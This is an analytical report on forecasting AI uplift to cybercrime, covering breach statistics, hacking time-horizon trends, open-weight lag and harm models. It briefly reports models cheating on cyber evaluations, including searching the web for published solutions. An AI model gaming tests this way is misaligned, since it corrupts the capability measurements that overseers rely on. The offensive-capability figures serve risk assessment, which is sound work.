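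Other counts have also risen. Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit research firm, found a record number of data leaks and losses among listed Japanese companies and their subsidiaries in the first ten months of 2026, according to ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026). The firm counts what companies announce publicly, so its count is a check on the commission's figures, though publicity affects both.

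South Korea's privacy regulator received 1,019 breach reports from January to October, compared with 447 in all of 2025 (유, 2026, *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어*). The monthly rate was 2.7 times as high. But 271 of these reports came from the public sector, where the leading cause was staff error or misconduct, such as sending a document to the wrong person. Attackers with AI did not cause breaches of that kind, so an analyst has to remove them before using the total as evidence of uplift.

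### From a flaw's discovery to its exploitation

A single flaw can seem to support all three claims. In an invented example, security researchers use AI to audit software that runs on many websites and find a critical flaw. News of the flaw leaks before the developers release a fix. Within five days of the fix, attackers break into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody reports mass exploitation.

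Discovery, leak and exploitation each need separate evidence:

- **Discovery.** AI helps to find the flaw, but it helps defenders. If attackers would otherwise have found it first, AI makes attackers worse off.
- **Leak.** Early news of a flaw gives attackers more time before everyone has installed the fix. It would do so even if a person had found the flaw without AI.
- **Exploitation.** A break-in on a decoy proves that someone has a working exploit. It does not reveal whether AI wrote it.

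Website owners may have installed the fix in time, so the lack of mass exploitation in those five days is not good evidence that AI fails to help attackers. Mass exploitation, if it did follow, would not be good evidence of uplift either, because skilled attackers can work out how to exploit a flaw by studying its published fix, even without AI. Their speed would have to be compared with how quickly they would have done it without AI.

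### How well does the sceptical reading hold up?

Factors other than AI could explain much of the autumn evidence. Defenders had learned to recognise agentic frameworks, officials were asking companies to look for breaches, and reports in Japan had been rising since June. Newspapers were also quick to suspect attacks. When the United States had a series of technology outages in November, officials attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

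Better detection and publicity explain the Japanese figures less well than the official warnings, because the jump was so large and was greatest among the largest breaches. Crime trends do not normally produce a fivefold jump from one month to the next. The timing is also consistent with an effect of AI. The FBI says ARTEX was in use by August, the NCSC dates the British rise to September, and the campaign against 1,200 websites began days before Japan's surge. These agencies work under different reporting rules, so a change in one country's rules cannot explain the whole pattern. However, their judgments are not fully independent, because they read one another's alerts.

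Japan's National Cybersecurity Office found that cases involving web systems surged in October, while ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, continued at a high level. If a common cause had increased all cybercrime, ransomware should have surged too. Agentic frameworks are good at searching websites for weaknesses, so we would expect this uneven growth if they were responsible. But a conventional attack on one widely used web service could have produced the same pattern.

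Attacks on Japanese web systems therefore very likely did increase, and AI agents more likely than not caused a substantial part of the increase. No published figure supports a more precise estimate of their share. Even a precise share would not separate the effect of the language model from that of the rest of the framework, since a free, well-packaged hacking tool can attract new attackers without any AI. Separating them would require running the same framework on the same targets with its model replaced by fixed rules, as in the fuzzing tests that removed the learned part.

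### Data that depend less on publicity

Researchers could test these conclusions against records kept for other purposes, because people don't compile those in response to news about AI, though each set of records has its own distortions.

| Record | What it could show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation | Whether attackers now turn published flaws into attacks faster | Defenders may notice the first attack late or never |
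| Cyber-insurance claims | Whether insured companies suffer more or larger losses | Insurers change whom they cover, and claims take months to settle |
| Ransomware payments | Whether criminals earn more | Payments fall when more victims refuse, even if attacks rise |
| Posts on criminal forums | Which AI tools ordinary criminals buy, use and complain about | Sellers exaggerate, and the most skilled groups may not post |

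The time to exploitation is the closest to a direct measure of attackers' speed, but it is easy to miscalculate. The average delay between disclosure and exploitation, taken over all flaws exploited so far, will be shorter for recent flaws even if attackers have not become any faster, because a flaw disclosed 30 days ago cannot yet have a delay of 60 days. Counting how many flaws attackers exploit within a fixed period after disclosure, such as seven days, avoids this problem as long as every flaw in the count was disclosed at least seven days ago.

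AI is now finding so many flaws that the share attackers exploit quickly can fall even as the number rises. Suppose attackers exploit 10 of 1,000 new flaws within a week in one year, and 20 of 3,000 in the next. The share falls from 1% to 0.67%, but defenders face twice as many urgent flaws. An analyst should report both the share and the number, and check whether the additional flaws are as serious as the earlier ones.

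Insurance claims allow a better comparison if the insurer also records each customer's defences. An analyst could follow the same companies over time, so that a change in the insurer's customers is not mistaken for a change in crime. If agentic frameworks are driving the increase, claims should grow faster among companies with many exposed web systems than among those with few.

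## Extrapolating capability from test results

Forecasters tend to start from tests, which researchers can repeat on every new model, because incident records describe only past attacks and often arrive months late. The most common measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons measure capability rather than uplift, but forecasters can extrapolate their trend across successive models.

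### How to estimate a time horizon

The research organisation METR introduced the method for software tasks in March 2025, and others soon applied it to hacking. It has four steps:

1. Time skilled people on a set of tasks that range from seconds to many hours.
2. Run a model on the same tasks and record which ones it solves.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
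4. Read off the length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original curve as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(*L*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model solves a task that takes a person *L* minutes. A more able model has a larger α, and β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup> minutes.

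A model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it can still complete some tasks beyond its horizon. Suppose a model has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and β is 0.6 (an invented value). The curve gives it a 50% chance on tasks of 79 minutes and a 17% chance on tasks of eight hours. Its 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, so it makes no sense to compare one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon.

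To get a trend, researchers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

*H*(*t*) = *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)/*d*</sup>

*H*<sub>0</sub> is the horizon at a starting date *t*<sub>0</sub>, and *d* is the doubling time. With a doubling time of five months, a horizon of 6 minutes grows to 12 minutes in five months and to about 32 minutes in a year.

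### Estimates of the doubling time

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a hobby project by a software engineer, gave an early estimate for hacking. Peters ran nine models once each on 552 tasks and estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on the tasks that the model solves half the time. The horizon doubled about every five months and reached 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Peters estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model, but for 40 Cybench challenges mostly used the time of the first team to solve each one. Those teams are among the fastest in the world, so their times make the tasks look short, which probably partly explains why the horizon was only a tenth of METR's for software.

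Peters later reported to a funder that the project led to the formation of a non-profit, Lyptus Research, so Lyptus's estimate is a better-resourced successor rather than an independent check. Lyptus used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the times. Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*: a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, or 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024. The two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

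The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of self-contained hacking tasks. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time.

| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
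| Peters, mid-2025 | since 2019 | 50% | about 5 months |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |

The two estimates that start in 2019 use the same method and some of the same tasks, yet one doubling time is nearly twice the other. The oldest model, GPT-2, probably accounts for most of the difference. If I extend the five-month trend back from 6 minutes, its horizon comes out at about 0.03 seconds, which is shorter than any task in the set.

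Lyptus put GPT-2 at about 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Neither number is very informative about modern attackers, so the estimates that start in 2024 are better for forecasting.

The level of a horizon is even less certain than its growth rate. Extending Lyptus's recent trend back from 3.2 hours in February 2026 gives about 70 minutes for June 2025, when Peters measured 6 minutes. Joining the two measurements into one trend would give a doubling time of seven weeks, but most of the apparent growth would be due to the change of test.

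AISI recalculated its 4.7-month estimate leaving out one model at a time and got results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But its estimate three months earlier was 8 months, so the uncertainty is wider than that range.

Software engineering draws on related skills, so its trend provides a rough check on the cyber estimates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, which implies a doubling time of 4.2 months between the two dates, although METR changed the tasks in between. Software progress has therefore been at least as fast as the recent cyber estimates and shows no sign of slowing.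 This agreement supports the estimated rate, but both trends use the same method and many of the same models, so they could share the same errors.

### Two models that beat the trend

In April 2026, two new models did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

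Both models also did well on AISI's cyber ranges, where a model starts with a foothold inside the network. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview completed the other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Woodward and Rogoyski write that as recently as March, the NCSC had reported that no public model could complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish.

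These results were ahead of the projected trend. AISI estimated an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, about seven months before the new models.

| Doubling time | Projected 80% horizon in April 2026 | Date when the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 × 2<sup>7/8</sup> = 29 minutes | January 2029 |
| 4.7 months | 16 × 2<sup>7/4.7</sup> = 45 minutes | August 2027 |

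Even on the faster trend, reliable success on eight-hour tasks arrived 16 months early.

However, that comparison exaggerates the jump. Six tasks is a very small sample, and a model that could solve only 61% of all tasks of that length would have a one-in-twenty chance of solving six chosen at random. Sonnet 4.5 is also a low starting point, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as below the cyber frontier. If the best model of September 2025 had a horizon of 32 minutes, the faster trend would give a horizon of 90 minutes in April.

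In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* gave a lower estimate for the frontier, roughly 2 hours with the same token cap. That is 2.7 times the projected 45 minutes, or about seven months ahead of the faster trend rather than 16. The estimate may come from a line fitted to several models rather than from the best one, so the true lead could be larger. Mythos Preview also found zero-days in real software, which suggests that the jump was not specific to the test.

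AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend, and by late November it had listed no newer doubling time among its posts. Forecasters should therefore use several doubling times instead of one. A 2-hour horizon would grow in a year to 5.7 hours with a doubling time of 8 months, 12 hours with 4.7 months, and 32 hours with 3 months. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of about 6 after one year and 32 after two, which is a good reason not to extend these trends very far.

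### What a larger token budget is worth

All of these horizons depend on how many tokens the model may use. When Lyptus raised the budget for GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million tokens to 10 million, the 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, as The Decoder reports. In terms of the trend since 2024, this is worth

5.7 × log<sub>2</sub>(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

Giving the same model five times the token budget thus appears to improve its result by the equivalent of ten months' progress on the trend. But *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary of the study, indicates that Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. The model therefore got a second attempt as well as more tokens, while its lucky successes still counted, so some of the improvement may not be due to the larger budget.

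The second chance alone could have a large effect. If a model has a 50% chance on every attempt at a 3.1-hour task, retrying each failure once with the same token budget raises its success rate to 75%. With β at 0.6, as in the earlier example, its 50% horizon would rise from 3.1 to 8.6 hours. This is an extreme case, because it assumes every failure is bad luck. If the model always solves half of the 3.1-hour tasks and never solves the other half, such a retry adds nothing.

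AISI appears to avoid this problem by counting a run as a success at a given budget only if it finished within that budget. In its tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, and that of one recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. If each doubling of the budget multiplies the horizon by the same factor, five times as many tokens would multiply it by 2.6 to 2.8, compared with Lyptus's figure of 3.4. Re-running only the failures therefore probably inflated Lyptus's result somewhat, but most of the gain looks real, equivalent to about eight months of progress rather than ten. The comparison is rough because the tests use different models and success rates. Lyptus could measure the inflation directly by re-running the same failures at 2 million tokens.

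Results from the cyber ranges give some support to the assumption of an even effect. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on the ranges, found that performance rose steadily each time computing power was multiplied, with no sign of a plateau.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

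The token cap also affects the doubling time, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one.

A fixed token cap is suitable for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. According to AISI, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2, and a serious attacker would spend more than that. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200 at the $60 an hour that professional testers earned in the Stanford comparison.

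### Why the numbers are uncertain

The tests are now too easy to measure the best models' horizons precisely. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so when a model solves nearly every task, the results set a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit. Software tests had the same problem in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lyptus's 10.5-hour horizon may also lie beyond the range of its test, since the unofficial summary lists the longest task as 6.8 hours. If so, the estimate depends on the fitted curve holding beyond the data.

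Saturation can also hide progress. If one model solves 95% of the tasks and its successor solves 98%, they look almost equally capable, although the successor may be much better at tasks the test leaves out. In RAND's re-test, the agent solved every challenge, so a better agent could not have scored higher.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing experts on them is expensive. AISI has only a few measurements of how long people take on its six longest tasks. METR (2026) had measured times for just 5 of its 31 software tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others.

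Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizon more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as assumed, for example, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

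But the growth rate does change if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose the horizon appears to grow from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 23.5 months, which is five doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If the short times are right but the 8-hour tasks really take 4 hours, there were only four doublings, or one every 5.9 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its stronger engineers to the harder tasks, which would cause an error of this kind.

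Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. On METR's software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steeply. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody has shown that hacking tasks follow the same pattern, but if they do, part of the early growth in cyber horizons came from tasks that were barely getting harder. The models of 2026 are past that range, so this cannot explain their progress.

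Some successes may come from cheating rather than hacking skill. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Peters had caught models searching the web for published solutions. Cheating raises scores, and if newer models are better at finding shortcuts, it will also make the trend look steeper.

For threat assessment, the most important limit of these tests is that nobody defends the targets. AISI's ranges contain a deliberate path for the attacker, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Suppose each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then ended the attack. Only 19% of attacks would get through all 32 steps unnoticed, so a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall only to about 43%. A longer horizon on undefended targets shows that more attacks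 are technically possible, but how many would succeed depends heavily on detection.

### Forecasting access from the open-weight lag

The most capable models are usually closed, but attackers can run open-weight models without safeguards or monitoring. The *open-weight lag* is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. It gives a simple forecast:

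date of open access = date of the closed model + lag

AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, from February. On the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus estimated a similar lag of 5.7 months for an earlier model, GLM-5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared general ability rather than hacking, judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

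A lag of 4 to 7 months from April 2026 would put the release of an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 between August and November. That forecast had an early test in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and scheduled its weights for publication later that month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with other models.

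| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed The Last Ones | not stated | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | not stated |
| Exploits that could run any code, of 41 | not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code they choose.

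The lag depends on which achievement is used to measure it. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, sooner than forecast. But it succeeded in only one of ten runs, compared with six for Mythos Preview and three for GPT-5.5. Its underlying success rate could still be close to GPT-5.5's, since a model with a 30% success rate would complete at most one run in ten about 15% of the time. Kimi K3 had not begun to catch up on the most serious kind of exploit. In a separate test, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long attacks but solved nothing in the hardest set.

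Researchers can measure the lag only for achievements that open models have already matched, so the average is too short. An achievement that takes two years to match will not enter the average for two years. AISI also warns that the recent lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A forecast should therefore give unmatched achievements a longer range than 4 to 7 months.

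If open models trail the frontier by a constant number of months, faster progress also leaves them with a smaller share of the frontier's horizon. If that horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an open model 4 to 7 months behind has 36% to 55% of it. If it doubles every 3 months, the same lag leaves the open model with 20% to 40%.

The gap may be smaller for a real attacker. The assessment switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a range run costing $85 with Opus 4.6 costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro is much weaker, but $85 would buy about 71 attempts with it. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) quotes Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company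 XBOW, as saying that cheaper models given more time can overtake the leading ones, which was not the case six months earlier.

If Kimi K3 has a 10% chance of completing The Last Ones on each attempt, nine independent attempts would give it about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once, roughly the same as Mythos Preview's chance on a single attempt. A test range allows repeated attempts because it resets after each failure, but on a defended network, early failures might alert the defenders.

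## Turning capability into an estimate of harm

A model with a longer time horizon can do more of the work in an attack, but the damage also depends on how many people attack, how often they try and what each victim loses. Doubling the horizon also does not necessarily double the chance of success. This example uses the curve that researchers use to estimate horizons, with the slope from the earlier invented example (β = 0.6). If a model's 50% horizon doubles from 2 to 4 hours, its chance of completing an eight-hour task rises from 23% to 35%, and its chance of completing a one-hour task rises from 65% to 77%.

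The simplest model of harm multiplies four inputs:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 100 criminals each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm, the average over many possible years, is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, harm triples to $60 million. If defenders then bring the success rate back to 2%, harm falls to $40 million, still twice the original.

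Because the inputs multiply, a 50% increase in any one of them adds 50% to the harm. AI therefore affects harm most through the input it can change by the largest factor. The number of attempts has no fixed limit, but a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a rate of 2% has a lot of room to rise and a rate of 60% cannot double. The accuracy of the estimate depends most on the input that analysts know least about. If the number of attackers could be anywhere from 30 to 300, measuring the success rate more precisely will hardly help.

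The inputs also affect one another. Suppose AI attracts 300 novices, who make 20 attempts each, succeed 1% of the time and cost each victim $100,000. The number of attackers quadruples, but total harm rises only from $60 million to $66 million. Multiplying the new number of attackers by the old averages would give $240 million.

A bottleneck can cancel gains elsewhere. In the example, AI raises the number of successful break-ins from 20 to 60 a year. If the criminals profit only by negotiating ransoms, and have enough negotiators for only 30 victims, they will collect from 30. Further improvements in hacking would add nothing to their income, but an AI system that negotiated ransoms could double it, even if that system had no hacking skill.

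### Nine attack scenarios

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, tried to put numbers into this equation. They combined types of attacker, target and method into possible scenarios, then dropped any that were unrealistic or too similar to others, and any in which they expected AI to make no real difference. They found uplift in most of the nine that remained, but because of that last filter, this is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole.

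For each scenario, they first estimated the four inputs without AI, using incident data and case studies, and an expert reviewed the result. They divided the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, the database that Anthropic used to classify its banned accounts. They assumed that an attack fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, if step 1 succeeded) × P(step 3, if step 2 succeeded) × …

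To account for AI, the researchers used two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks in each test by difficulty and picked five from each. Experts then estimated every input for an attacker whose AI system could solve a given task and all the easier ones. An expert might say that the chance of getting into a network rises from 10% to 12% with a system that solves an easy task, and to 20% with one that solves the hardest. No data connect test scores to real attacks, so this conversion relies entirely on judgement.

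Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI capability. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

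The team combined the estimates in a *Monte Carlo simulation*. Each round picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results of many rounds show how likely each level of harm is. This avoids the exaggerated range produced by multiplying all the lowest values and then all the highest. If each of four independent inputs is probably within a factor of 2 of its best guess, their product is probably within a factor of 4, but multiplying the extremes would give a factor of 16.

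The table compares attackers who have the best AI of October 2025 with attackers who have none. Attacker levels run from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

| Scenario | Attacker level | Estimated harm | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | up the most | up |
| Data theft | 2 | up | not up |
| Selling access to hacked systems | 2 | up | up |
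| Overloading websites with traffic | 3 | up | up |
| Ransomware, small company | 3 | up | up |
| Ransomware, large company | 3 | down | up |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure site | 4 | up | up |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure site | 4 | up | up |
| Espionage | 5 | down | not up |

The estimated harm was significantly higher still with an AI system that solved every task in both tests. No single input explained the increases across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected criminals to worry about the police and to run short of infrastructure. Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

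### Weak points in the SaferAI model

The two decreases are probably in large part a side effect of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the loss per attack, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the loss without AI is most likely $1 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $20 million. The average is then $4.1 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely loss to $1.2 million but narrows the range to $0.5 million to $4 million, the average falls by 62%, to $1.55 million, even though the most likely loss has risen. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The simulated experts' responses also included the argument that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, so part of the decrease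 may reflect a real effect.

The simulated experts can be compared with human experts only for ransomware attacks on small companies. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The estimates for the eight other scenarios may therefore understate the harm considerably.

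The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. Their average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so it depends heavily on a minority of very high values. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

The choice of tests is a more basic problem. Neither test involves deceiving people, yet phishing shows the largest increase. That result depends on the simulated experts' assumptions about AI-written emails, and phishing trials would be better evidence. Even for hacking, systems with similar test scores can perform very differently. The agent programs ARTEMIS and CyAgent did about equally well on Cybench, but ARTEMIS did far better on the university network that Lin and colleagues used. The SaferAI model would give both the same value for every input that depends on Cybench.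 The model also cannot distinguish a system that just manages to solve every task from a much better one.

### Predicting uplift by regression

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using data from trials instead of experts' judgement. They would fit a regression of the form

*U* ≈ β<sub>1</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*B*<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>*n*</sub>*B*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here *U* is the uplift that a trial measured for an AI model, each *B* is the model's score on a public test, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. Researchers could then predict a new model's uplift from its test scores within days. They would run new trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a set threshold.

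This would require trials of many AI models, all with the same tasks and similar participants. The equation has two weights to estimate, one for each test score, so it would nearly always fit the results of two trials perfectly, even if it were useless. Ten models would be a more reasonable minimum. With 80 people per model and a shared control group of 80, that would take 880 people.

Nothing close to this exists for hacking. The only cyber result in Vaccaro and colleagues' table is Meta's trial of Llama 3, for which they list no uplift figure. The more recent trials by RAND and by Yu and colleagues used different tasks and different kinds of participants, so researchers cannot simply pool them. Results for a single model can also vary. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on planning tasks related to biological weapons, the table lists an uplift ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's original report and 1.5 from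 a later report.

The form of the equation also causes problems. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio of success rates is infinite and a regression can't use it, though a difference in success rates would avoid this. The equation would also need a term for how people use the model, since nearly everyone failed RAND's challenges with a chatbot, but failure was less common with a coding agent. Forecasters care most about models that are better than any in the data, and the fitted weights may not hold for those models.

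### The cost of cybercrime today

To express uplift in dollars, an analyst needs to know how much cybercrime already costs. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This consists of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, another $200 billion in losses and recovery spending by businesses and institutions, and $100 billion in spending on defence. The total includes online fraud but leaves out losses that are harder to measure, such as stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations.

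The business figure starts from a UK government survey in which 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% had suffered a harmful outcome, and their worst incident had cost £8,260 on average. That averages about $726 across all businesses. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to cover other incidents, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the UK economy to the world's. The result is about $176 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

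They acknowledge that the factor of 3 is a subjective judgement. If the worst incident accounted for the whole cost, the total would be about $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on an affected business were as costly as the worst one, the total would be about $1.2 trillion.

With a baseline this large, even a small percentage increase is a lot of money. A rise of 2% would add $10 billion a year, and a rise of 20% would add $100 billion, enough to reach thresholds at which some AI companies say they would need further safeguards.

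Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that such a rise could not be detected directly in existing data. Comparing two years would cancel out some of the uncertainty in their estimate, because the same scaling factors would apply to both. But the survey covered 2,180 businesses, and its percentages imply that only about 150 suffered harm. If the standard deviation of those businesses' losses were five times the average, the standard error would be about 40% of the average, so a 20% rise would be far too small to detect. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malware and changes in the labour market for fraud.

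### Worms and the power grid

Very large attacks are too rare to establish a trend, so they need a different approach. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies worms that destroy or lock data. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. The paper estimates that two such worms in 2017 caused large losses, with about $1 billion of damage from WannaCry and about $10 billion from NotPetya.

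Both worms used powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked. The attacks came within two months of the leak, which suggests that a lack of such "elite exploits" had held attackers back. If so, AI that removed just this bottleneck could greatly increase the risk.

To estimate by how much, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents, who considered a scenario in which freely available AI without safeguards lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit within three months.

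| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | AI that helps with elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The relative increases, roughly three- to fivefold, are more credible than the dollar amounts. WannaCry and NotPetya were the only data-damaging worms since 2009 to cause at least $1 billion of damage, and their combined damage averaged less than $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti consider the respondents' baseline of $10 billion to $15 billion implausible. Their own model, which multiplies attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the likely damage, implies that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10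 billion a year.

The survey ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the capability in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call these dates conservative. On a set of known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Elite exploits may also be unnecessary. Scientific American describes a laboratory prototype of an AI-powered worm that does not depend on a single weakness.

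An attack on the US power grid has no such single bottleneck. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026) estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. By comparison, the AI Safety Newsletter reports that Iranian hackers shut down one UK power plant for four days in July 2026.

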